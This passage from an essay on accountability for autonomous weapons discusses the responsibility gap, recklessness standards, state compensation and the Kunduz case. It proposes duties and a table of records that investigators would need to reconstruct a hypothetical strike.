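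Courts may also make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was nearest. Bo cites aviation research showing that pilots continued to be blamed even as automated systems took over control. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and not the company. In the strait, the nearest person would be the officer who activated the weapon. She would fail the tracing condition if nobody had told her the error rates, but a court might still blame her because her name is on the log.

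One proposed remedy is to punish people who knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians. Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues that recklessness or *dolus eventualis* would better capture their wrongdoing. This would cover the officer who launched over the busy coast knowing the figures. It would not necessarily make every risk a soldier takes a crime, since recklessness usually requires an unjustified risk, and the 4 per cent risk on the quiet stretch might be justified. But Bo finds that even this lower standard would often not be met, because working with such systems changes what people notice and understand. An officer who trusts the weapon too much may not see the risk, in which case she has not consciously accepted it. And if the Statute excludes recklessness, judges can't add it themselves, because the Statute forbids them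 to extend crimes by analogy.

Holding a state responsible does not depend on anyone having had a guilty mind, and the state could be made to compensate the driver's family. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, would go further and have states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful. This would cover harm caused by the undetectable software fault. Current law is far from this, and the Kunduz claim failed even though nobody disputed whose bombs had killed the boys. Compensation also would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for the death.

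A law could create new duties, requiring developers to disclose error rates, commanders to have the traffic counted, and operators to watch the weapon and stop it where they can, with criminal penalties for serious failures. In her 2025 article, Bo expects prosecutions to move towards failures of supervision and risks that people could foresee and understand. When she wrote, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. An official convicted of hiding a test result would not be convicted of killing the driver. Sparrow could fairly object that this still doesn't assign responsibility for the death itself, though the same is true when a court convicts an employer of carelessness after a fatal accident.

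The responsibility gap therefore seems real but narrower than Sparrow feared. Clear duties would close much of it for a weapon like the one in the strait, because people chose the threshold and the coast. The gap would remain where everyone did what could reasonably be asked and the weapon still hit the lorry. The ICRC's principle that people stay accountable for their legal assessments does not make a reasonable assessment blameworthy.

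### Records needed to reconstruct the decision

These duties can be enforced only if someone can establish who knew what. An investigator in the strait would need records from every level.

| Decision | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Aim and target category | The order and its limits, the analysis linking launchers to the attacks, who approved the category |
| Target profile | The version in use, test results including failures, conditions set by the legal review, what the approver was told |
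| Mission limits | Area, hours, number of strikes and excluded zones, each change with its time and author, the traffic count and its date |
| Activation | Who activated the weapon, the briefing and legal advice she received, other weapons considered |
| Engagement | Sensor data, match score, software version, state of the radio link, any attempt to stop the strike |
| Aftermath | Damage and casualties, earlier false matches, who received the reports and what they did |

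The weapon could generate most of the engagement records automatically, but they would show only what the machine did. The officer's knowledge has to be recorded before the strike, because afterwards she has a reason to remember it differently. The essay on The Cove about a commander with 90 seconds to decide proposes that an operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one before approving a strike. In the strait, the officer could state aloud how many lorries she expected the weapon to hit. If she said "about one", the recording would be strong evidence of knowledge. If she said "none", it would lead investigators to whoever briefed her. The essay also proposes that a second person approve higher-risk strikes and that a later review record the model used and the checks made.

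Records must also survive. When German soldiers reached the sandbank near Kunduz, almost eleven hours after the bombs fell, the bodies were gone. The prosecutor's evidence included 164 folders from the defence ministry, but the recordings from the aircraft mattered most, and they were reliable because someone had secured them at once. Nobody from the task force can visit a lorry on an enemy coast, so the weapon's data may be the only evidence the force has. If the enemy jams the link and then shoots the weapon down, any data it has not yet transmitted is lost.

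An armed force that expects blame may prefer to keep fewer records, but records can also protect people. The colonel's radio traffic was among the best evidence in his favour, and an officer who had counted 40 lorries at 12:50 would want a copy of the count.
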